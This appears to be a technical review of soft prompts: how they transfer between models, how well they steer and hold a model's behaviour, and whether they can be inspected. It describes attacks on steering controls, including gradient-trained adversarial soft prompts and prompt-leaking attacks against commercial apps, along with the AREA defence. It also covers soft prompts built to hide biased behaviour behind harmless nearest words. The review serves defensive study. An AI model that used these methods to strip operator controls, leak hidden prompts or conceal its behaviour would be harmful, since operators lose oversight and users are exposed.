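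Task tuning carries over to other tasks of the same type. With the MNLI projector, the converted QNLI prompt scores 73% of the way from a random prompt to T5-XXL's own QNLI prompt. For SNLI, the figure is 92%. On other types of task, converted prompts score close to a random prompt.

A soft prompt can sometimes work on a different model if the two models are closely related. On SST-2, an MNLI projector from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large gave 76.1%, compared with 50.2% for a random prompt, and one from T5-base to T5-XXL gave 70.0%, compared with 49.0% for a random prompt.

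### Does the projector use the source prompt?

The projector's success within task types may not depend on the source prompt. A projector trained on laptop reviews might produce much the same sentiment prompt whatever prompt it receives. That output would work on restaurant reviews, because prompts transfer between sentiment tasks on a single model, and it would fail on inference tasks. The scores would then look much like those in the table.

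One measurement by Su and colleagues fits this explanation. They compared each projected prompt with T5-XXL's own prompt for the same task by measuring the overlap in activated neurons. With the laptop projector, the average overlap was 51.0% for the other sentiment tasks and 46.0% for tasks of different types. Two ordinary T5-XXL prompts for different tasks overlap by 46.1% on average. So for tasks of a different type, the projected prompt was no closer to T5-XXL's own prompt than a T5-XXL prompt trained on another task would be. The MNLI projector's results, 56.7% and 53.4%, fit the explanation less well.

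Feeding the projector a random prompt would be a simple check. If T5 still did well on restaurant reviews using the projector's output, the score would not show whether RoBERTa's prompt had transferred to T5.

Su and colleagues also used the projected prompts as starting points for further training on T5-XXL. On SST-2, training from the laptop projector's prompt reached the score of ordinary prompt tuning 19 times faster than training from a random start. The speed-up was 18 times with the MNLI projector's prompt, even though that prompt had been no better than chance before training. The type of task mattered more on QNLI, where the speed-up was 1.1 times with the laptop projector and 20 times with the MNLI projector. Some of the benefit may therefore come from starting with vectors of a suitable size for T5-XXL, and some from what the projector learned about the type of task.

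### Why altered text carries over and altered vectors don't

Adversarial text often works on models it was not made for, as AdvGLUE shows by testing each example on several surrogate models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why vectors behave differently. Text and pixels have the same meaning for every model that receives them, but vectors act on a model's internal representation, which differs from one model to another.

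Their argument starts with a network that turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and computes its output as $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the output weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is a rotation. Its output is

$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^\top w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x) = f(x).$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input that fools one will fool the other.

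Now add a vector $\delta$ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. For a vector of length $\varepsilon$, the largest effect on the first network comes from pointing it along $w$, so $\delta = \varepsilon w/\lVert w\rVert$. The output of the first network then changes by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$, and that of the second by $\varepsilon\, w\cdot(Qw)/\lVert w\rVert$. Dividing the second change by the first gives the transfer ratio,

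$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. In two dimensions, a rotation by 90 degrees makes $R$ zero, so the vector has no effect at all on the second network.

If $Q$ is a random rotation, $Qw$ points in a random direction, and $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so the average of $R^2$ is $1/H$. The average size of $R$, ignoring its sign, is about

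$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

For a width of 4,096, this is $\sqrt{2/12{,}868}\approx 0.012$. On average, the vector has about 1.2% of its original effect on the second network, and half the time it pushes the output in the wrong direction. The chance of keeping at least 10% of the effect, in either direction, is less than 3 in a billion.

By Gupta and colleagues' formula, the size of the effect falls as $1/\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the network's width, so quadrupling the width halves the effect. They describe this decline as exponential, but only the probability of strong transfer falls exponentially.

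The algebra was meant for attacks, but it is the same for a vector that helps the model. Applying it to a soft prompt is still an extrapolation, because a prompt passes through many non-linear layers and two real models differ by more than a rotation. The 1.2% figure therefore doesn't predict how much accuracy a copied prompt would retain.

#### Tests on real networks

Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten CIFAR-10 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single change that would make a classifier assign all of them to another chosen class. They added the change to the pixels in one version and to the activations of an internal layer in the other.

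The pixel changes worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers not used in the search. The activation changes worked on the classifiers used in the search but had little or no effect on new ones. Allowing larger changes didn't help, and neither did searching against up to seven classifiers at once.

Changes at the first layer sometimes transferred between image classifiers, perhaps because the networks' representations have not diverged much by then. Soft prompts enter even earlier, but each language model learns its own embeddings, so language models do not share an input space the way image classifiers share pixels.

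Gupta and colleagues found that adversarial soft prompts for one language model generally failed on independently developed models but often worked on fine-tuned versions of the same model. The similarity of the models' representations fit this pattern. The average cosine similarity between representations of the same text was above 0.9 for fine-tuned versions of one model and below 0.05 for independently developed models.

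Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models arrange the same texts, ignoring rotations. For some pairs of independent models, CKA was as high as 0.99. Like the two networks in the linear argument, such pairs may arrange texts in nearly the same way but in different coordinates.

### Would aligning the embedding spaces be enough?

In the linear example, someone who knew $Q$ could convert the vector exactly. Adding $Q^{-1}\delta$ to the second network's representation has the effect $(Q^\top w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\delta) = w\cdot\delta$, the same as adding $\delta$ to the first network's. For real models, one could estimate such a map from words that appear in both vocabularies.

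In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) tried moving soft prompts between three models that combine text and images. Stable Diffusion generates pictures, OWL-v2 finds objects in pictures, and a version of CLIP classifies pictures. For each pair of models, they used more than 40,000 shared words to fit the linear map that best predicts a word's embedding in one model from its embedding in the other.

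The map worked well for ordinary words. For words left out of the fitting, the converted embeddings did nearly as well as the target model's own in most cases.

Trabucco and colleagues trained 4,800 embeddings to represent 40 visual concepts, such as a particular toy duck, starting from ten different words per dataset. When they limited how far each embedding could move from its starting word, half the distance to the next-closest word was enough for full performance on the original model. An unrelated starting word worked as well as the concept's own name. For example, one embedding whose closest word was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase.

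These embeddings lost much of their performance when converted for another model. The researchers conclude that the solutions are specific to one model and resemble adversarial perturbations, since a small shift away from a word overrides its meaning. In Stable Diffusion, the shift took effect mainly in the last layers of the text encoder. An embedding that started as "strawberry" and was trained for "sombrero" still produced strawberries when only the early layers were used.

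This result suggests that prompts fail to transfer for a deeper reason than mismatched coordinates, though errors in the map may also contribute. A map can keep "cat" and "dog" apart and still distort shifts much smaller than the distance between them. Trabucco and colleagues found that random points near a word also convert well, but this test doesn't rule out such distortion, because those points only need to keep the nearby word's meaning.

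*Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) also uses shared words, but it describes each source vector by its similarity to a set of common tokens, then searches for vectors in the target model with the same similarities. When Wang and colleagues used this method to transfer a prompt from their two-layer model to Llama2-7b, it reached 62.4% on SST-2, better than copying (55.3%) but well below using no prompt (78.7%).

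### Recent attempts at transfer

Wang and colleagues did much better with their own method, POST, which trains a prompt on the large model using public texts instead of the original task's data. The training aims to make the large model give the same answers as the small model does with its prompt, and to make its answers change in the same way as the small model's when the prompt is added.

With IMDB reviews as the public texts, POST reached 90.0% on SST-2. That is higher than the small model with its prompt (78.8%) and the large model without one (78.7%), but lower than a prompt trained directly on the large model using SST-2 data (94.8%). The choice of public texts can matter a lot. On MPQA, POST scored 87.4% with SST-2 sentences and 76.2% with BoolQ questions.

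To test whether similar representations help transfer, researchers compared two small two-layer models that had the same starting weights and were trained on the same books. Only one was trained to imitate Llama2-7b. Before transfer, soft prompts on the two models averaged 74.9% and 73.7% over five tasks. After transfer, prompts from the imitating model averaged 82.5%, and those from the other model averaged 73.1%.

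This supports the idea that prompts transfer more easily between similar models, but imitation also makes the small model's answers more like the large one's, and POST learns from those answers. POST also trains the large model's prompt for 6,000 steps, so its success doesn't show that the original vectors were useful to the large model.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) provides the best recent evidence for direct copying. It trained prompts of one to three vectors on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, to find objects in 20 sets of specialised pictures. It then inserted the prompts unchanged into a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. Scores are in mean average precision, which measures, from 0 to 100, how accurately a model finds and labels objects.

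| Model | No prompt | Prompt trained on Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.9 | 10.7 |

The copied prompts raised the newer model's average score by 0.8 points, about a fifth of the 3.9 they added to the original model's. They raised the score on 13 datasets by an average of 2.9 points and lowered it on the other seven by an average of 3.1. These are single runs in a setting where scores vary by 20% to 28% between random seeds, so the average gain could easily be noise. A second comparison in the same paper lists 11.6 instead of 10.7 for the copied prompts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

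In the same study, copying a soft prompt's vectors worked better than translating the prompt into words, which any language model can read. For the translation, the study had Qwen3-VL-8B describe the objects it was detecting with the soft prompt in place, then condensed the descriptions into a written instruction. On Qwen3.5-9B, the instruction scored 9.3, lower than with no prompt, and the copied vectors beat it on 18 of the 20 datasets.

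Both models belong to the Qwen family, so their embedding spaces may be unusually similar. The prompts also started from the embedding of a space character and stayed close to it, which may have limited the harm a copied prompt could do. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026), which trains a model to turn soft prompts into text, assumes without testing that soft prompts don't normally transfer between models and that each model would need its own translator.

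Training a new prompt on the new model avoids the need for transfer, but the settings that worked on the old model may not work on the new one. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* repeated its training method on Gemma-4-12B, a model from a different family, and chose the settings using a few held-out training images. The prompts gained an average of 11.0 points over eight datasets on those images, but 0.8 on the test images.

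### What carries over when the model is replaced?

If a company replaces the model behind its review classifier with an independently developed one, it will probably have to retrain its soft prompt. An attacker who has collected misspelt reviews that fooled the old system can try them on the new one immediately, because text needs no conversion. Such adversarial text may therefore remain effective after the company has replaced the original prompt.

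None of the studies described here took texts that fooled one prompted model and tried them on another model with a newly trained prompt. In the linear argument, altered inputs carry over perfectly because the two networks compute the same function. A newer language model may handle misspellings better, so some old attacks would fail. Others may have depended on the old prompt as well as the old model, and could stop working once the prompt changes.

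The prompt is more likely to keep working if the replacement is only a fine-tuned version of the old model. The evidence comes from adversarial prompts, so the company would still need to test its own prompt on the updated model, with both ordinary and altered reviews.

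## Can soft prompts be relied on to control a model's behaviour?

A control surface is a part of a system that someone can use to set its behaviour. For a language model, the candidates include written instructions, LoRA, vectors added to the model's internal activations, and soft prompts. Suppose a bank trains a soft prompt so that its assistant explains accounts clearly and declines to recommend investments. To rely on that prompt, the bank needs four things.

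1. The assistant behaves as intended on ordinary questions.
2. It goes on doing so when a customer's message or an attached document pulls it towards a recommendation.
3. Staff can inspect the prompt and find out what it makes the model do.
4. The prompt stays safe when someone reuses it, for instance in another product or next to another team's prompt.

### Producing the behaviour

Soft prompts do well on ordinary inputs, including tasks much harder than classification. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took models that other groups had improved with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. They tried to reproduce each improvement by adding a soft prompt to the model as it was before that training. They collected the improved model's answers, kept those that an automatic checker accepted, and trained the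 soft prompt's 256 vectors to make the earlier model give the same answers.

The prompt recovered at least 90% of the improvement in 22 of 23 settings, which covered maths, programming and multi-step computer tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, one model went from fixing 24.9% of the bugs to 45.7%, compared with 44.1% for its counterpart with reinforcement learning.

Some of these ratios are less impressive than they look. One prompt "recovered" 200% of an improvement, but that improvement was only 7 extra successes in 267 attempts, and the prompt added 14. For the single prompts, Zhang and colleagues report the saved version that scored best on the test benchmarks, which inflates the scores. In a further experiment, they used the final versions of four prompts, which recovered 92.4% of the improvement on average. That is probably the fairest figure, although they chose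 the training settings using one of the four benchmarks.

A written instruction had much less effect than the soft prompt. The maths soft prompt for GPT-OSS, a model with 20 billion weights, mainly made the model question its intermediate results before moving on. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the older model's next-word probabilities and the improved model's. The soft prompt closed 86.8% of that gap, while a written instruction to question and check each intermediate result closed 2.1%.

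Soft prompts can also make a model safer. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) trained them to reproduce the effect of a guard model, a separate model that screens for harmful content. Across versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the prompts did better than either LoRA or adding activation vectors on measures of both safety and usefulness. They needed less than 1% extra memory and less than 10% extra computation, far less than running two models.

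### Low cost, easy removal and unchanged weights

Efficiency is a large part of the case for soft prompts. Zhang and colleagues served GPT-OSS to up to 32 users at once, each with a different adaptation. With soft prompts, the model produced text within 1.5% of its normal speed. At 32 users, it was 2.4 times as fast as with small LoRA adapters. The soft prompts added 256 positions to inputs of 20,480 tokens, an increase of only 1.25%, and the relative overhead would be higher for short messages. The comparison also leaves out the case where every user needs the same LoRA adapter, which an engineer could then merge into the weights.

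The bank can also easily delete its soft prompt, which restores the original model exactly. If it had retrained the weights instead, it would need a copy of the old ones to do this, and removing just one of several behaviours trained together would be difficult.

A soft prompt can change a model's behaviour while it is in use, even though the model's weights stay the same. Zhang and colleagues trained prompts for maths, programming, science and instruction following, put all four in front of the same model, and tested it on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers safe requests and refuses unsafe ones. The score rose from 80.4% to 88.2%. This was an improvement, but none of the prompts was for refusals, and a different set could have lowered the score. Zhang and colleagues warn that freezing a model doesn't guarantee that it will keep its safety properties when a prompt is added.

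### Why text can pull a model away from its instructions

Holding is harder than producing, because instructions and ordinary text usually reach a language model through the same input. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the problem with a simple model of prediction. Let $f$ be some property of the coming text, such as its style, and let $q(f)$ be how likely the model thinks that style is after what it has read so far. The probability of a next token $w$ is then

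$$P(w) = \sum_f q(f)\,P(w \mid f),$$

where $P(w \mid f)$ is the token's probability, given the text so far, if the style is known to be $f$. Whoever writes the context can change $q(f)$, the model's estimate of the style.

For example, suppose "ugh" has a probability of 0.1% in formal text and 5% in casual text. If the context makes formal text 90% likely, the model gives "ugh" a probability of $0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.59\%$. A few casual sentences might lower the estimate for formal text to 20%, which would raise the probability of "ugh" to about 4%. If the operator could set $f$ to "formal" directly, the probability would no longer depend on the estimate and would stay at 0.1%.

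A soft prompt is only part of the model's input. It can make the model assign a high probability to the desired style, but the text that follows also affects that probability.

### A control channel that the text cannot write to

Castillo and colleagues tried to give the operator direct control of $f$. They pretrained Mancelle-3B, a model with 3 billion weights and a separate input for descriptions of the text it should write.

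1. They cut the training documents into segments and spliced segments from different documents together. This made the preceding text a poor guide to what came next.
2. They ran each segment through another model, Gemma 3, and used a sparse autoencoder to break Gemma's internal activations into 65,536 features. Many such features correspond to something a person can name. After filtering, merging and selecting the features, they had 844 labels.
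3. During pretraining, an encoder read some of the labels that were present in a segment and some that were absent. The decoder could read the encoder's output, but nothing passed from the decoder back to the encoder.
4. The decoder also learned to predict the labels of the next segment, so that the model can supply its own labels when nobody is steering it.

The labels come from the very segment that the decoder has to predict, so they contain information that the earlier text lacks. If $C$ is the earlier text, $Y$ the segment and $F$ its labels, the labels lower the best possible prediction loss by

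$$H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F) = I(Y; F \mid C),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty and $I$ is the information that the labels add. The model can therefore predict better by relying on the labels, and splicing the documents increases the advantage. After training, an operator steers the model by shifting the labels towards a concept. The operator can work out the shift from example texts or have a small trained component derive it from a one-sentence description.

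### How well did the steering hold?

Castillo and colleagues tested robustness on 50 concepts with ten instructions each. A language model rated how clearly the concept appeared in each reply, on a scale from 0 to 2. The attacker added material after the instruction to try to remove the concept while keeping the reply fluent. In the black-box attacks, the attacker saw only the replies and searched for effective text, either by having a language model propose and revise it or by training an attacker model. In the white-box attack, the attacker used the model's gradients to train a soft prompt of four vectors.

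The table compares Mancelle-3B with Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size. The researchers had used the same steered conversations as for Mancelle to train this Pythia to follow a steering signal in its ordinary input. The middle column counts only concepts that the method had steered successfully before the attack.

| Model and steering signal | Score kept, revised text | Concepts removed, trained attacker | Score kept, soft prompt |
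|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Mancelle, from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia, written instruction | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Pythia, list of labels | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

Models without this training did worse against revised text. Written steering instructions kept 26% of their score on Qwen2.5-3B and 19% on SmolLM3-3B, both of which had far more pretraining than Mancelle. Written instructions and LoRA kept about half their score or less against the soft prompt.

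Percentages can make a method look good even if it barely steered the model, so the final scores matter too. Mancelle ended at 1.06 and 0.97 under the soft-prompt attack, and no method in the main comparison ended above 0.60.

These models differ in their data and training, which could explain some of the gap, but a smaller experiment removes most of that doubt. Castillo and colleagues trained a 412-million-weight version of Mancelle and a 399-million-weight ordinary model on the same data. After the attacks on the input, Mancelle's concept scores ranged from 1.25 to 1.50, while the ordinary model's best score was 0.83.

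Mancelle's protection is mostly limited to attacks on the input. Mancelle also feeds a learned vector for each token into 14 of its layers. In the test where it kept 81%, the attack derived those vectors from its four input vectors. An attacker who could set them freely removed most of the steering. Attacks that changed the internal activations weakened Mancelle about as much as they weakened the other methods. Both kinds of attack are possible for someone who runs the model, but not for people who can only type text.

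This kind of control also has to start in pretraining, so a developer can't add it to an existing model. Mancelle answered 35.0% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 38.6% for Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen2.5-3B. Castillo and colleagues attribute Mancelle's slightly lower score than Pythia's to training on the same data nearly ten times. Their tests also don't address the bank's problem of keeping a concept out of a reply, because they measure whether one stays in.

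### Where would a tuned soft prompt fall?

The steering methods that Castillo and colleagues compared with Mancelle were written instructions, LoRA, two kinds of activation vector and the two versions of Pythia. Only the attacker used soft prompts, so the experiment shows that four trained vectors can override other controls, but not how well a soft prompt would hold if the operator used one to steer the model.

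Mancelle's labels and a soft prompt at the front of a decoder-only model both influence later text without being influenced by it. But a soft prompt has to share each head's attention with that text, while Mancelle's decoder reads its labels through a separate attention step, where ordinary tokens don't compete. Mancelle also learned to depend on its labels throughout pretraining, whereas a soft prompt is added to a model that was pretrained without it.

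A soft prompt could lose much of its control if something else draws the model's attention away from it. Zhang and colleagues restricted which tokens could attend to the GPT-OSS maths prompt. It kept 80% of its effect when only the reply's tokens could attend to it, and 33% when only the input's tokens could. The model apparently has to keep attending to the prompt while it writes. These figures come from a single prompt, with no measure of their uncertainty.

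### A soft prompt that backs up a written rule

The closest direct evidence on whether prompts keep control under adversarial input comes from prompt leaking, in which a user gets an application to reveal its hidden system prompt, the developer's instructions placed before every conversation. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, and 1,064 of them leaked their prompts. About 52% of the applications that leaked had a written instruction against revealing the prompt.

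To see why such instructions fail, Yang and colleagues compared the average attention that generated tokens paid to the defensive instruction, $A_{\text{def}}$, with the attention they paid to the attacker's message, $A_{\text{adv}}$. The ratio

$$\frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}} + A_{\text{adv}}}$$

tended to be lower in successful attacks, and the difference was already there at the first token of the reply. Low attention could be a symptom of the failure as well as its cause.

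Their defence, AREA, keeps the written system prompt and the written rule, and places a soft prompt right after the rule. Training minimises

$$\lambda_t \mathcal{L}_t + \lambda_b \mathcal{L}_b + \lambda_u \mathcal{L}_u,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is low when the first token of the reply attends to the rule more than to the user's message, $\mathcal{L}_b$ is low when the model answers attacks with the refusal that the rule prescribes, and $\mathcal{L}_u$ is low when replies to harmless questions stay close to those of the undefended application. The three $\lambda$s set the balance. Training used 200 ordinary questions and only 20 attacks.

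The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on a test with 200 attacks and 50 system prompts. A language model scored everything from 1 to 10. Consistency measures how closely the application's behaviour matches its behaviour without a defence.

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of replies | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| Soft prompt instead of the system prompt | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
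| Written rule plus soft prompt (AREA) | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

A soft prompt can make a model follow a written rule much more reliably, with a small loss in quality. Replacing the whole system prompt with learned vectors stopped slightly more leaks but damaged the application. Yang and colleagues think the damage occurred because real system prompts contain many rules, and the training examples don't cover all of them.

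AREA also did well against attacks written with knowledge of how it works. Leakage was between 1.00 and 1.34, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 without a defence. A more demanding test repeatedly rewrote the attacks and kept those whose replies came closest in meaning to the true system prompt. After 90 rounds, the similarity reached about 0.67, within the 0.61 to 0.75 range that the undefended application scored in the previous test. The replies were mostly paraphrases. A real attacker couldn't compare them with the hidden prompt, so this is close to a worst case for that kind of search.

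None of these adaptive attacks used the defended model's gradients. This matters because Pythia's written steering kept 85% of its score against revised text but less than half against a trained soft prompt. An operator who keeps the model's weights private may reasonably care more about attacks through text. AREA is also a narrower use of soft prompts than the bank's, because the rule is still written in words. Like DefensiveTokens and AnchorPrompt, it strengthens one known kind of resistance, but it doesn't establish that a soft prompt can maintain whatever behaviour a developer chooses.

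### Can anyone read a soft prompt?

Lester and colleagues tried the obvious way to inspect a soft prompt, which is to look up the nearest word to each vector. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that someone can train a working prompt whose nearest words form almost any text they choose.

Let $P$ be a prompt of $L$ vectors, $E$ the embeddings of the chosen text, and $\ell(P)$ the ordinary training loss. Their method minimises

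$$\ell(P) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert P - E\rVert_2^2}{L},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly the prompt is pulled towards the text. They started from the embeddings of the text and trained prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, with 62 unrelated texts for each.

| Task | Ordinary prompt | Prompt tied to unrelated text | Overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, 2 labels) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
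| SST-5 (film reviews, 5 labels) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| AG News (topics) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subj (fact or opinion) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| TREC (types of question) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One soft prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews, and its nearest words were a line of computer code. Prompts kept close to a correct description of the task did no better than those kept close to unrelated text.

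Part of the explanation is that each word is the nearest one for a whole region of the embedding space, and each region contains infinitely many vectors. Because the model has many layers, small differences between vectors in one region can lead to very different outputs. In the GPT-2 family, an SST-2 prompt tied to unrelated text lost 1.2% of its accuracy in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights. Very short prompts, with only four vectors, were harder to match to the chosen text without losing accuracy.

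These prompts were built to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary prompt's nearest words are always meaningless. Where the match with the chosen text was looser, task-related words sometimes appeared, such as "terrible" in a prompt for film reviews.

Newer results suggest that the words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors often show only where training began. Zhang and colleagues found that, in soft prompts for six models, 84% to 100% of the vectors were still nearest to their starting word. But in five of the models the vectors had moved far from that word, with a median cosine to it of 0.25 to 0.34. In the sixth, GPT-OSS, they had barely changed direction, yet the trained maths prompt closed 86.8% of the distance to the improved model, compared with about 2% for the untrained starting vectors. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that the nearest words look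 like gibberish and that using them as a written prompt loses all of the soft prompt's gain.

#### Translating a soft prompt into a description

*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of soft prompts and task descriptions, so that it could describe soft prompts for tasks it had not seen. The researchers tested each description by giving it to the original model as a written prompt. The model's outputs overlapped with the correct ones by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.70 for the soft prompts, so the descriptions kept about 32% of the performance. An older method, InSPEcT, which has the model describe its own internal activations, kept 13%.

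The 32% figure understates how well the translator reads, because even the human-written task descriptions scored only a little higher than the translated ones. Most of the missing performance must therefore come from things that a short task description leaves out.

An inspector would most want to know those missing things. The translator learned from descriptions of what each task is, and its outputs don't explain how the soft prompt solves it. If the bank's prompt also made the assistant favour one of the bank's own products, a translator trained this way would not have learned to report this.

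The translator can also describe a task wrongly in wording that gives the reader no sign of the error. For SST-5, where the model rates film reviews on five levels, the translator described the task as sorting sentences into invitations, calls for retweets and other information.

Looking at a prompt's effects may be more useful than looking at its vectors. Zhang and colleagues compared next-word probabilities with and without their maths prompt and found that it encourages checking. Words like "But" and "Check" became more likely, and "So" and "Thus" less likely. This method only reveals effects on the inputs that someone thinks to try. A comparison on maths questions would miss a behaviour that appears only when a customer mentions pensions.

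### Reusing and combining prompts

A soft prompt's nearest words can be faked, so a prompt supplied by someone else can hide its behaviour behind a harmless description. Khashabi and colleagues give the example of a prompt for ranking job applications that treats a minority group unfairly. The buyer tests it only on applications from other groups.

Soft prompts made without malicious intent can also interfere with one another. When Zhang and colleagues placed their four prompts one after another, the average score rose from 50.4 without prompts to 67.8, matching the score of a method that retrains all the weights. But adding the programming prompt lowered the instruction-following score from 66.7 to 64.6, and adding the maths prompt then raised it to 68.4.

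Removing one prompt has similar side effects. Taking the maths prompt out of the set lowered the science score by 6.5 points and raised the programming score by 1.9. A developer can restore the original model exactly by removing all the prompts, but removing one of several can change how the others work.

Text placed before a soft prompt also affects how well the prompt works. Zhang and colleagues put unrelated text in front of the prompt in half of the training examples, to prepare it for use after other prompts. The combined prompts recovered 99.9% of the improvement with this preparation, compared with 87.0% without it. A team that trains its prompt alone and later places it after something else may therefore lose some of the effect. Moving the prompt to an independently developed model usually fails altogether.

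### Are written prompts a safer choice?

A written prompt is easier to review, edit and move to another model than a soft prompt. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* turned soft prompts into written descriptions, which worked no worse on GPT-4o mini, a model from another developer, than on the Llama model they were made for. The soft prompts themselves could not be used on GPT-4o mini, because outside users can send it only text.

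Reading a prompt doesn't show whether it will work, though. About half of the applications that leaked had prompts prohibiting leaks. Written prompts can also be sensitive to small changes in wording, as Khashabi and colleagues note from earlier research. But reviewers can at least tell what the author of a written prompt wanted, whereas they have to run a soft prompt to learn what it is meant to do and how well it does it.

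AREA keeps the rule in words and adds a soft prompt to strengthen it. Reviewers can read the rule but not the soft prompt, so they can't rule out that the soft prompt does more than strengthen the rule. The soft prompt may also be incompatible with existing software. When Yang and colleagues tried AREA in three working agents, they had to convert the vectors into ordinary tokens to use the agent framework, so those results don't test a soft prompt.

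### What to test before relying on a soft prompt

The bank should first compare its soft prompt with no prompt and with a carefully written instruction, on questions that were not used to train the prompt or choose its settings. It should train the soft prompt several times from different random starts, because one good result may be luck. If the written instruction works equally well, it is the better choice because staff can read it.

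The next adversarial tests should target the complete assistant, with the soft prompt and any written rules in place. Some attacks should search over text inputs, as an outsider would, and others should use the model's gradients to show how much the text searches may have missed. Long documents and long conversations need separate tests because the soft prompt may get a smaller share of the model's attention in them. The bank should score usefulness as well as obedience, because otherwise an assistant that refuses every question would pass.

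The bank should also test behaviour that the prompt isn't supposed to affect, such as refusals of dangerous requests and answers on unrelated subjects, with and without the prompt. If several prompts will run together, the bank should test that exact combination in the order it will be used, and repeat all these tests whenever it adds or removes a prompt or updates the model.

When a soft prompt comes from another supplier, it is safest to train a replacement on the bank's own data. If that isn't possible, staff can change one detail at a time, such as a customer's name, age or nationality, and check that the model's answers change only when they should.

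No number of successful tests can rule out a rare failure. If a failure has probability $q$ on each message, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tests is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $q \approx 3/n$, so after 1,000 tests without a failure, a rate of 0.3% is still plausible. At 100,000 messages a day, that would be 300 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that customers' messages resemble the test messages, but messages from an attacker won't resemble them.

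The bank should therefore enforce its most important limits outside the model. Ordinary software can check whether a customer is allowed to make a transfer, whatever the assistant has written. In their survey, Yang and colleagues found a travel-planning application whose developer had put the access key for a map service in the system prompt, where a leak exposed it. A better defence against leaks would have helped, but storing the key where the model couldn't read it would have removed the problem.
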